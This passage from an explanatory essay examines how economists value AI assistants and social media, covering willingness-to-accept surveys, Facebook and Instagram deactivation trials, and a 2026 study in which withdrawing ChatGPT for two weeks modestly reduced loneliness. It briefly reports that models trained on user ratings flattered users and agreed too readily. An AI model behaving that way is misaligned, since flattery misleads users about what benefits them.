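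The size of the error depends on where the curve starts to diverge from the real answers. If the gap grew steadily from zero at $100 to 5.5 points at $500, the mean would be about $11 too high and the total about $15 billion too high. The $500 limit, however, lowers the estimate. The two errors would cancel out if the 12% who refused $500 wanted about $590 on average. That is quite possible for people whose work depends on AI, so the total may still be an underestimate, but nobody knows how much those who refused would really accept.

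The increase between the two surveys is also less certain than it looks, because the two means may have different upper limits. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis presented a survey with the same $98 mean, though he dated it to the end of 2024. The highest offer on his slides is $400, which 12.2% refused. Joining the shares he lists with straight lines, up to $400, gives a mean of $98.06. This suggests that the earlier mean counts values only up to $400, while the later one counts them up to $500. If the 2026 curve also stopped at $400, its mean would be about $106, and the value per user would have risen by 9% instead of 27%.

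The total also depends on the number of users. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used February's figure of 48% of adults using generative AI. By August, a month after their survey, it was 55%, which would raise the 2025 total to about $133 billion. With both changes, the surplus would have grown by about 11% between the surveys, compared with the 48% implied by the published totals. The increase in the median is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on the highest offer or the number of users.

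### Does it matter that nobody had to quit?

Survey respondents who say they would give up AI for $10 don't actually have to give it up. In the survey on Collis's slides, 44% of users said they would accept $1 to go without AI for the month. Some of them probably had little use for it, but others may have answered without much thought.

When no money was at stake, people asked for too little to give up Facebook. According to Collis, valuations were 3.5 times as high when researchers enforced the choices as when they didn't. People may find it easy to imagine a month without a product until they have to go through with it. If the same ratio held for AI, the 2026 median would be about $40. But nobody has tested that ratio for assistants, and people use Facebook for different things.

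Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers could bias their results, but argue that the bias probably affected both surveys, so the change between them is more informative than either survey's estimate. This argument holds only if the bias stayed the same. By 2026, more people had used AI long enough to know what they would miss, so their hypothetical answers may have become more accurate. Part of the rise in the median could then reflect better guesses about a value that had hardly changed.

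Repeating the 2019 design would be a fairly cheap way to check. Researchers could make the same offers, carry out one choice in 200, and compare the answers with those of a group who knew their choices would not be carried out. Enforcement would be harder. Facebook shows when an account was last active, but a person who has agreed to give up all AI tools could use a chatbot on a friend's phone or read an AI summary above their search results.

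### Why people ask for more than they would pay

People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. There are several possible reasons. A person's budget limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. Losing something may also feel worse than gaining it feels good. And when a product has always been free, some people refuse to name a price because the idea of paying annoys them.

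The 2019 study shows how large the gap can be. In a separate exercise, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had people choose the best and worst from lists of possible losses, such as a year without Facebook or a year of earning $500 less. The answers were closer to WTP than to WTA because respondents were in effect comparing the loss of Facebook with the loss of their own money. On average, they considered a year without Facebook worse than earning $10 less but better than earning $100 less. Yet the median Facebook user had wanted about $38 to give it up for a single month. Some people in the exercise may not have used Facebook, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two methods still gave very similar rankings of products by value, with a correlation of 0.91.

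When WTP is low and WTA is high for the same product, researchers have to decide which one answers their question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA in 2026 because their respondents already had access to AI. That seems right for a study of what users would lose, and it matches a deactivation experiment, which also takes the product away. But if people ask for more partly because they dislike any change to their routine, WTA will overstate how much better off they are than if they had never started using an assistant. WTP is the more natural measure for people who haven't started using one.

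*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness to pay for assistants. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries chatted with four language models without knowing which was which. After each of four conversations, they stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10. The instructions described a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for buying, in which the researchers would pick one model at random and sell a subscription, at the cost of providing it, to anyone who had bid at least that much. In one practice example, Bob bids $8 for a model that costs $3, so he gets a subscription for $3.

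Participants were told that a purchase could follow their bids, unlike the people in the surveys of AI users. The researchers explained only at the end that no one could buy a subscription, and they call the bids hypothetical in their paper. The average bid was $2.96 a week, the median was $2.50, and 18% of bids were zero.

The median comes to about $11 a month, almost the same as the 2026 median WTA for giving up all AI tools. The match is a coincidence and isn't evidence that the gap between WTP and WTA disappears for assistants. Participants in *PRISM-X* were bidding for one extra model, built on a small version of Meta's Llama, and could still use ChatGPT for free, whereas the survey respondents were considering a month with no assistant at all.

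The bids are more useful for comparing the models. Participants bid 43 cents a week more for a model trained on their own earlier ratings than for the standard version, and 33 cents more for one trained on everyone's ratings. In 72% of cases, participants bid the most for the model they rated highest. But the two models trained on ratings were more likely to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and participants tended to rate such conversations higher. Someone who bids straight after a flattering conversation may therefore be paying for something that doesn't benefit them.

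Some participants found the procedure difficult. Kirk and colleagues tested them on examples like Bob's. Participants bid 50 cents less, on average, for each question about the amount to pay that they answered correctly. Those who understood less may have treated their bids as ratings of the model, or not realised what they could end up paying. A yes-or-no offer avoids this confusion, which is one reason to prefer it for large surveys.

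### People who refuse every offer

Some people turn down any sum, perhaps because they dislike the idea of being paid to change their behaviour or don't believe the money will come. Economists call these refusals protest answers. They don't measure how much a person values the product, but they are hard to tell apart from very high valuations.

Corrigan and colleagues had to decide how to treat missing and extreme bids when they auctioned a year without Facebook. Of 133 students at a large university, 41 declined to bid and two asked for more than $50,000. The median valuation was $200 if these 43 students were left out, and $600 if they were assumed to have valuations in the top half. In a sample of 138 people from the local community, the same choice changed the median from $100 to $200. Neither approach is obviously correct. A student who declines to bid may think the experiment is silly,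 or she may run a society whose members she can only reach through Facebook.

Researchers learn even less from a single yes-or-no question, because it doesn't distinguish among the people who refuse $500. Suppose 3% of the 2026 respondents would have refused any amount on principle. Each counts as $500, so together they add $15 to the mean. Excluding them would lower the mean from $124.50 to about $113 and the total by about $16 billion. The median would change much less. Asking people why they refused would help to separate someone who relies on AI for her job from someone who objects to the offer.

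### Whose dollars count

The same sum of money also matters more to some people than to others. Suppose two users would each need at least $50 to give up AI for a month, and one lives on $2,000 a month and the other on $10,000. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume, the first person is giving up five times as much wellbeing. Adding up surplus in dollars treats the two losses as equal.

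Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant relationship between income and the 2026 answers once they accounted for how people used AI. The total therefore doesn't just reflect how much richer people value their assistants. But the example of the two users still applies, because they gave the same answer despite having different incomes. Reporting surplus separately for each income group would let readers apply their own weights.

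### Why one month can't simply be multiplied by twelve

The annual totals are based on the assumption that each month without AI would be an equal loss to users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that people would want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give it up for a year, which would make the totals too low. For example, a translator who lost access for a month might only postpone some jobs, but she could lose clients if she went without it for a year.

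Evidence from Facebook gives this some support. In 2019, the median price for two weeks was 2.7 times the price for one week. The price for a month was 4.5 times the weekly price, slightly more than the 4.3 weeks in an average month. Corrigan and colleagues also compared a day with a week, after subtracting each student's price for a single hour to remove the nuisance of deactivating an account. The average price for a week was almost nine times the average for a day, but the median price for a week was less than seven times the median for a day. So a minority of users seem to find long absences much harder, while for a typical user the price rises roughly in line with the length of the absence.

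There are also reasons to expect later months to cost less. In the question about AI, people stop "tomorrow morning", which leaves them no time to finish a project or find another tool. Over a year, they could hire someone, learn to do more themselves or get used to going without. People may also revise their price after time away, as Facebook users did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. None of the surveys of AI users asked about more than a month, so we can't tell from them which of these effects is larger. If a trial removes an assistant for two weeks, it is therefore most useful to ask participants their price for those two weeks.

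## How deactivation experiments work, and what they found for social media

Researchers can use stated prices to measure how much people value a product and to identify who would stop using it for a given payment. They can then randomly choose which of those people get the offer. Allcott and colleagues designed their 2018 Facebook experiment this way.

### Deciding who stops

The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements for a study of "internet browsing". The advertisements didn't mention giving up Facebook, because that might have attracted people who already wanted to quit. About 1.9 million people saw the advertisements, and 2,743 received an offer. All 2,743 reported using Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day.

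Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, each participant first stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their Facebook account for four weeks (their willingness to accept, or WTA). The researchers then offered about a third of participants $102 and almost everyone else nothing. A participant who had asked for $60 therefore deactivated her account if she was offered $102 and kept using it if she was offered nothing. The experiment couldn't measure how four weeks without Facebook would affect someone who had asked for $300, because she kept using her account whichever of these offers she received.

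Allcott and colleagues therefore compared only the 1,661 people, 61% of the total, who had asked for less than $102. Of these, 580 got the offer and 1,081 did not. Comparing everyone who stopped using Facebook with everyone who continued would have put all the people most attached to it in the second group.

Both arms also had to deactivate Facebook for 24 hours at the start, so people who found this too much trouble could drop out of either arm, not just the one that had to stay off Facebook for a month. This requirement also meant that the stated prices covered the loss of Facebook and not the nuisance of deactivating an account.

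A Facebook profile page disappears when its owner deactivates the account, so the researchers used a program to check about four times a day the pages of people who were supposed to be off Facebook. It emailed anyone whose account was active. Accounts in the treatment arm were inactive on 90% of checks, compared with 2% in the control arm. In the treatment arm, 7 of the 580 people missed the final survey, as did 17 of the 1,081 in the control arm, too few to affect the results much.

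### When some people go back early

Excluding participants who break their promise to stay off Facebook can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. Suppose that giving up Facebook does nothing for wellbeing. In both the treatment and control groups, 80% of people are having a good month and rate their lives at 7, while the rest are having a bad month and rate theirs at 5, so each group averages 6.6. If the people in the treatment group who are having a bad month are the ones who go back to Facebook, excluding them raises that group's average to 7, and giving up Facebook seems to have added 0.4 points.

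The intention-to-treat effect avoids this by keeping everyone in the arm that chance put them in:

intention-to-treat effect = average for everyone offered the payment − average for everyone in the control arm

This is the effect of offering people money to stop. It is usually smaller than the effect of stopping, because some people who get the offer don't stop. To estimate the effect of stopping, researchers divide by the difference that the offer made to behaviour:

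complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share of time off in the treatment arm − share of time off in the control arm)

For Facebook, the divisor is about 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. The published wellbeing effect of 0.09 SD is a complier effect, so the intention-to-treat effect was about 0.08 SD. The two hardly differ because compliance was so high. If the offer had changed behaviour only half the time, the complier effect and its margin of error would both have been twice those of the intention-to-treat effect.

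The complier effect is the effect of stopping social media use on people who stop because of the payment. The estimate is correct only if the offer affects their wellbeing in no other way, but receiving $102 might itself make people happier. In the first survey, an extra $10,000 of income was associated with only 0.027 SD higher wellbeing, so the $102 probably made little difference, unless a windfall feels very different from ordinary income.

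### What changed in four weeks without Facebook

People who stopped gained about 60 minutes a day. They also reported spending less time on other social media, perhaps because they picked up their phones less often. They watched more television alone (0.17 SD) and spent more time with friends and family (0.16 SD). But when the researchers gave them a minute to list friends they had met in the past week, they named no more than the control group did.

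They also spent eight minutes a day less on news and knew less about current events. An index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. On the quiz that made up part of the index, abstinence lowered the score by a modest 0.14 points, compared with a control-group score of 7.26 out of 10. Abstinence also made political views somewhat less polarised.

The overall index of subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction improved most (0.12 SD), followed by anxiety (0.10 SD), depression (0.09 SD) and happiness (0.08 SD). Allcott and colleagues report that self-help programmes, group training and individual therapy have effects about two and a half to four times as large.

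Daily text messages gave a less clear result. The researchers asked people how happy or lonely they felt right then, or which emotion best described the last ten minutes. The estimated effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none was statistically significant. The surveys had asked people to look back over four weeks, so the texts come closer to measuring experienced utility. People may have felt slightly better from hour to hour, but by too little for the experiment to detect. Or their overall view of the month may have improved more than their feelings during it. The effects measured by text also didn't grow from week to week, so there was no sign that a longer break would have helped more.

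The experiment found a much smaller effect on wellbeing than correlations had suggested. Before it began, participants who used Facebook more had lower wellbeing. If Facebook use had caused that entire difference, the reduction in use during the experiment would have raised wellbeing by about 0.23 SD, more than twice the gain observed. The correlation could be larger because people with low wellbeing use Facebook more, or because something else, such as low income, both lowers wellbeing and increases use. Facebook could also do harm that takes years to build up, which a four-week trial would miss.

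People who were less happy at the start, or who had less of a social life offline, gained more from stopping. The researchers found no difference in gains between people who mostly scroll and those who comment and chat, though they had also expected that people who mostly scroll might gain more.

Some of the change in behaviour lasted. A week after the experiment, 11% of the treatment arm still had inactive accounts, compared with 3% of the control arm. Several weeks later, people who had deactivated their accounts reported using the Facebook app about 22% less than the control arm. But among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's records, the reduction was only 8% and could have been due to chance.

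### Asking for the price again

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether a month off Facebook would change how much people valued it. In October, just after participants learned whether they would be staying off Facebook for weeks 1 to 4, the researchers asked how much they would need to be paid to stay off it for weeks 5 to 8. In November, after weeks 1 to 4, they asked the same question. They told participants that each answer had a 50% chance of being the one that counted, so participants had a reason to answer honestly both times.

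Suppose Ana stopped and Ben carried on, and they gave these prices for weeks 5 to 8:

| | Price in October | Price in November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $90 | $78 | −$12 |
| Ben | $90 | $94 | +$4 |

effect of abstinence on the price = −12 − 4 = −$16

Ben's change shows how the price would have changed anyway. Prices rose in the real control arm, and some people explained that they didn't want to be off Facebook over Thanksgiving. Subtracting Ben's change from Ana's removes this kind of shift.

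Ana knew in October that she would have spent a month away by the time weeks 5 to 8 began. If she had foreseen that the month would weaken her habit, she would have named the lower price then, and her answer wouldn't have changed. The $16 therefore measures only what she failed to predict. She may have learned that life without Facebook was better than she thought, or projection bias may have led her to expect to keep wanting it as much as she did in October. The design can't separate the two explanations.

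In the real experiment, abstinence lowered the price people asked by $14 to $18, or up to 14%. That may overstate the effect. People who had just seen an offer of $102 seem to have used it as a guide when they named their October price, which was well above what they had asked for weeks 1 to 4. If they had partly forgotten the $102 by November, that would also have lowered their prices.

A 14% fall would leave most of the consumer surplus from Facebook intact. Allcott and colleagues weighted participants to resemble American Facebook users, counted any price above $1,000 as $1,000, and estimated an average WTA of $180 for the first four weeks. Across 172 million users, that is a consumer surplus of $31 billion, which a 14% fall would reduce to about $27 billion.

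The same experiment supports opposite conclusions about whether Facebook is good for its users. People felt slightly better without it, and about 80% of those who stopped for four weeks thought the break had been good for them. But afterward they still wanted a substantial sum to stay off Facebook for another four weeks.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing different people. The wellbeing results cover only people who asked for less than $102, whereas the $180 average includes the 39% who asked for more. Perhaps those 39% would be worse off without Facebook. But within the group under $102, effects didn't vary consistently with price, and even people with lower prices wanted to be paid.

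Mistaken predictions can explain part of it too, but probably not most. Someone who had concluded that she was better off without Facebook would have stayed away without being paid, and few people did. Many may have valued things that the wellbeing index left out, such as keeping up with the news or taking part in online groups. The experiment doesn't settle whether the index or the price should count for more, which is again the question about experienced and decision utility.

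### A control arm that also stops

Participants who give up a product differ from an ordinary control group in more than how much they use it. They have also promised to stop, logged out and perhaps told their friends about the study. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having the control group stop too, but only for a week.

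Academic researchers ran the experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta's researchers were among the co-authors, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block publication. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had agreed to stop using the platform for $25 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 27% of them to be paid $150 if they stayed off for six weeks, and the rest to be paid $25 if they stayed off for the first week.

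This design makes participants in both arms feel that they are in a study about giving up social media. It should also reduce differential attrition, since neither arm is disappointed by getting no offer. The drawback is that the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks off social media, rather than the effect of stopping compared with never stopping. If a single week off had lasting benefits, the control arm would share them, and the estimate would be too low. However, the control arm was free to return at least a week before the four-week period covered by the final survey, so only a fairly durable benefit could have biased the estimate in this way.

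| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Reduction in time on the app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Reduction in time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No significant change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Where this would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

Emotional state combines how often people felt happy, depressed and anxious. The figures are complier effects. Intention-to-treat effects would be only slightly smaller, because the offer cut days of use by almost 90%. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes across the project.

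Some differential attrition remained, with people in the six-week arm about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. To see how much this could matter, the researchers removed the extra respondents under the most and least favourable assumptions about who they were. Deactivating Facebook still improved emotional state in both cases, but deactivating Instagram could have worsened it very slightly.

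The times in the table come from the participants, about a quarter of the total, who let the researchers track their phones. People who deactivated Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who deactivated Instagram spent essentially all of it that way. The 2020 trial therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and similar uses, and it provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. In 2018, by contrast, participants reported using other social media less.

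The loss of news knowledge also looked different in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024). People who left Facebook knew less general news, but an overall index of knowledge did not change significantly.

Some groups may have benefited more than average. Leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people aged 35 and over more than younger adults. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the difference among the four Instagram groups fell just short of statistical significance, so another trial would need to confirm these differences.

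### Blocking the internet on people's phones

If people replace one app with another, blocking all of them might have a larger effect. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group blocked the internet for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so each served as a comparison for the other.

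Only 266 people set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed to it, kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Everyone received the same payment whether or not they complied, so money can't explain differences between the groups, but it also gave people no incentive to keep the block on.

Phone use still fell by about half in the first group, from 314 to 161 minutes a day. That group's wellbeing rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with a rise from 4.45 to 4.54 among those still waiting. Castelo and colleagues report the first group's gain as 0.46 standard deviations (SD) and describe the effect of giving up Facebook as a fifth as large. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Castelo and colleagues divided by the SD of people's changes in wellbeing, while Allcott and colleagues used the SD of people's scores. Judging by the published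 standard errors, the SD of scores in the phone study was about 1.16 points. The first group gained 0.31 points more than the waiting group, which is about 0.27 SD, or three times the 2018 Facebook effect.

Mood ratings collected by text message also suggested a benefit this time. Average mood in the first two weeks was 6.62 out of 10 with the block and 6.02 without it. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, since the group with the block began with slightly higher wellbeing. The stronger evidence is that this group's mood rose during the two weeks while the other group's stayed flat.

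About a third of participants had dropped out by the end, at similar rates in both groups. At the start, 83% said they were motivated to use their phones less, so the results apply best to people who already want to cut down.

Castelo and colleagues also analyzed people who complied, but they dropped everyone else, which gives up the protection of random assignment. The gain in wellbeing was almost the same either way, at 0.50 for compliers and 0.45 for everyone (in their units). They conclude that cutting down may be enough. We would also expect similar gains if some of the improvement came from joining a study about using phones less.

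### Are the effects small, or just what people expected?

Marginal Revolution discussed the 2020 results in a post titled *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025). The effects are equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (2025), Allcott and Gentzkow call this meaningful but perhaps smaller than social media's fiercest critics would expect. They add that their co-authors disagree about how far the results apply elsewhere.

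Other researchers doubt that there is an average effect. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled social media experiments and concluded that the mean effect was "no different from zero", as quoted in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt, who argue that social media harms young people, introduced a reply in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, which attributes Ferguson's result to errors in his data. *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* objects that their own tables don't clearly show a benefit.

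A more recent pooled analysis, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, found a 0.28 SD reduction in depression. The effect was significant in trials that limited use but not in those that required people to stop completely, though the difference between the two types of trial was not significant.

The large trials are more informative than these averages. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The smallest and largest effects, 0.02 and 0.47 SD, both came from trials with about 150 people or fewer. Weighting the estimates by precision gives an average of 0.11 SD, nearly twice the 2020 result for Facebook. The best evidence therefore suggests that stopping has a small average benefit. But the true effects behind an average can vary widely, as *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality,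 Part 1"* points out. One participant in the 2018 trial went back to reading books and playing the piano, while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people she liked.

Expectations are a harder problem, because people always know whether they have given up Facebook. They may report feeling better to please the researchers (a demand effect), or they may really feel better because they expected to. Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues list demand effects among the common weaknesses of research on young people and social media. In the 2018 trial, two-thirds of participants agreed beforehand that people who used Facebook less would soon find they didn't miss it, so many already expected a good outcome.

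Allcott and colleagues tested for demand effects by asking participants whether they thought the researchers had an agenda. In both arms, 62% saw no particular agenda or weren't sure. The effects of deactivation were similar whether or not participants thought the researchers wanted to show Facebook was bad. This makes it less likely that participants just gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but splitting the sample makes the test imprecise. The test also can't detect a placebo effect, since people can feel better because they expected to, without having any view about what the researchers want.

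Measures that don't rely on self-report help more. In the 2018 trial, a small minority of the people who deactivated their accounts left them inactive after the payments ended, which suggests that they, at least, meant what they said. But later use fell much less in the phone records than in the full set of reports, which included people's own estimates. This may be because the two figures cover different groups of people, or because participants exaggerated how much they had changed.

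Castelo and colleagues also measured attention with a computer task, and performance improved by 0.23 in their units. People who expect to concentrate better may try harder, so expectations could still affect their scores, but the task is harder to fake than a survey answer. Even the group still waiting to start the block reported significantly fewer lapses of attention after two weeks with full internet access, although its scores on the task hadn't improved. Its reported improvement was about a quarter as large as that of the people who had started the block.

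In the 2020 trial, the control arm also deactivated for a short time, so both arms had reason to think they were in a study of quitting. This was the strongest precaution in any of these trials against people's expectations affecting their answers. But participants still knew whether they were giving up Instagram for one week or six, and Allcott and colleagues accept that this could have influenced what they reported. The effects are so small that if about 4 in 100 people in the six-week arm had moved their answers up by one step because they expected to feel better, that alone could account for the result.

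## The 2026 experiment that withdrew AI assistants for two weeks

Between May and July 2026, Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, and her colleagues offered 625 regular ChatGPT users money to go without AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. They published the results in November as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, although most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. The effect is about as large as that of leaving Facebook on overall wellbeing in the 2018 trial. The evidence is weaker than in that trial because the sample was smaller and far more people dropped out of one arm than the other.

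Zhao gave Dolan (2026) two reasons for the study in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*. Research on AI and wellbeing, including some of her own, had concentrated on companionship, but one large analysis found that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Many experiments had also asked people to start using AI, and she wanted to know what happens when people who already depend on it have to stop.

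### Who stopped, and how the researchers checked

The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and use Chrome as their main browser. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part.

About 85% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection. But Dolan reports that four-fifths had used AI for social purposes at some point, so some of the effect could come from losing those conversations, even though they were rare.

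The experiment grouped people by how much they used AI assistants and how long they had held their accounts, then randomly assigned some in each group to stop for two weeks. Everyone else stopped for one day, a shorter version of the control group's week off in the 2020 Facebook trial. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations on each person's ChatGPT account, so it could detect messages sent to ChatGPT from a phone, but not those sent to other assistants.

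Participants filled in a survey a week before the break, four more during it and a follow-up two weeks after it ended. They also answered eleven short daily surveys about their mood, their work and the people they had seen. Among those who completed the survey at the end of the break, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules throughout, according to the extension and their own reports.

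### Less loneliness, but no clear change in mood

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | 0.10 SD lower (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | 0.16 SD lower (p = 0.02) |
| Number of people seen in person | Significantly higher |
| Time spent socialising | Average difference not significant (p = 0.077), but the gap widened significantly during the break |
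| Social support | Higher |
| Emotional state | No significant difference |
| Broader psychological wellbeing | No significant difference |
| Time spent working | No significant difference |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect is zero. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero.

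Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. With the precision they achieved, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the estimate would usually not have been significant, and any significant estimate in the right direction would have been almost double the true effect or more. The 0.10 estimate may be too high for this reason alone.

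Loneliness was one of four primary outcomes, alongside emotional state, subjective wellbeing and psychological needs. If a break from AI changed none of them, and the four were unrelated, there would be an 11% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The outcomes are related, so the real chance is somewhat smaller. The follow-up result comes from the same people, so it adds less reassurance than it seems to.

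The trial was also too small to show that mood stayed the same. At the follow-up, emotional state was 0.08 SD better in the two-week group, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to +0.22. The improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial, 0.06 SD, falls well inside that range. The 2020 trial's Facebook sample was about 30 times as large as this trial's full sample.

Participants didn't work significantly longer or shorter hours without their AI assistants, although most had used them mainly for productivity. They may still have got less done. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the study did not establish whether the quality or quantity of their work changed.

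A much smaller study suggests how losing an assistant could affect people even if their working hours didn't change. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, through four working days without language models. Some put tasks off until the study was over. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and an English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. With ten people and no control group, the study can't show how common such problems are. But someone who delays a difficult report for two weeks would look unaffected in a survey of working hours.

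The two-week group was still using AI less at the follow-up, so its lower loneliness then doesn't necessarily mean that a short break has lasting benefits. Among the 172 members of that group who shared their records, ChatGPT use was lower in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it. The records had no comparison group, so some of this drop might have happened anyway as summer began, but the two-week group also reported less AI use than the one-day group. It is also unclear whether the benefit grew from 0.10 to 0.16 SD, because the second estimate is less precise and only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up.

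### Asking people instead of the assistant

The older theory of social displacement holds that time spent with a technology replaces time spent with other people. Zhao and colleagues propose that assistants can also displace company by providing practical help. Someone who needs help may have to ask another person, and the conversation often goes beyond the question. If the caterer can't ask her assistant how long a cooked ham will keep, she may ring her sister, who tells her and then talks about the children. With the assistant, she gets the answer faster and never makes the call, even though she wasn't trying to avoid her sister or find company in a chatbot.

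Some participants described this mechanism, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. Others reported fewer distractions or feeling more present in conversations, which would be a different one. But according to The Jerusalem Post, about 42% of the written responses described little or no change in social interaction. This doesn't contradict the main result, because people may not notice a small change, and a small average effect doesn't require everyone to change. But it does suggest that the participants who turned to relatives and colleagues weren't typical of the whole group.

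Participants in the Korean diary study did ask other people for help, but they felt that this burdened the people they asked, which gave them a reason to avoid it. One feared being called a "finger prince", slang for someone who bothers people with questions they could easily look up. Two who had to ask anyway found human help more useful than a language model's. Another participant thought that a year without the models would make discussions between people more active.

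Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which fits the theory, since they had more time to get out of the habit of asking others. But if each extra hour with an assistant displaced some human contact, people who used it more each day should also have benefited more, and they did not. This may be because hours are a poor measure of how much human contact AI displaces. A programmer might spend four hours a day on code she would otherwise have written alone, while someone else spends ten minutes on questions he used to ask his father. The trial was also too small to compare subgroups reliably. People who took up ChatGPT early may differ from later users in age, job or temperament, so the length of use may not be what mattered.

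The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate change. In its simplest form,

indirect effect = effect of the break on socialising × link between socialising and loneliness

Suppose the break increases socialising by 0.15 SD, and people who socialise 1 SD more are 0.3 SD less lonely. The indirect effect is then 0.15 × −0.3 = −0.045 SD, a little under half of the total effect of −0.10.

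Random assignment guards against bias in only the first of the two numbers. The experiment did not randomly assign participants to see more people, so reverse causation or a common cause could explain part of the link between socialising and loneliness. If they explained half of it, the true indirect effect in the example would be about −0.02 SD. The analysis also found that social satisfaction might account for some of the fall in loneliness, but being satisfied with one's social life is nearly the same as not feeling lonely. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say only that these changes "may help account for" the result.

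### People who would not stop for $40 a week

The results apply only to people who would give up AI for $40 a week, or about $174 a month. The curve that reproduces Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey results for March 2026 suggests that about a quarter of American users would refuse that amount. The share is probably higher among daily ChatGPT users, since regular users wanted more money than occasional ones. However, people in that survey knew they wouldn't have to stop using AI.

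The people who refuse might react quite differently to a break. They could include a freelancer who would have to work every evening without an assistant, or someone with a disability who uses one to write to friends. Suppose a quarter of all users would refuse, and a break would make them 0.30 SD lonelier. The average effect on all users would be

(0.75 × −0.10) + (0.25 × 0.30) = 0

There is no evidence that going without an AI assistant would make people above the price limit lonelier. In the 2018 Facebook trial, among people who asked for less than $102 to stop using Facebook, the effects of stopping didn't vary consistently with the payment they asked for. But neither experiment can show what happens to people above its price limit.

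### An $80 bonus and a $5.71 bonus

The two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they kept to the break. The one-day group earned $5.71, one day's share of $40 a week. Participants in both groups could also earn $22.25 for completing the surveys, so someone who did everything received $102.25 in the two-week group or $27.96 in the one-day group.

The extra money could have affected the answers directly. A lonely person might spend $80 on two dinners with friends, and a well-paid participant might be more inclined to report a good experience. The bonus also gave the two-week group a reason not to admit to using an assistant that the extension couldn't detect, so the true compliance rate may be below 81%.

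The effect on who stayed in the study is a bigger concern. In the two-week group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the one-day group. The two-week group lost fewer people despite having the harder task, probably because they had more to gain by staying. After their day off, people in the one-day group still had weeks of surveys ahead for little money. The 2020 Facebook trial also paid its groups unequally, but the gap there was only about two percentage points.

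Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finished in each group may have differed. Suppose sociable people with busy evenings were willing to keep answering surveys for $80 but not for $5.71. The finishers in the two-week group would then include more sociable people and look less lonely, even if the break had done nothing.

### How much the missing answers could matter

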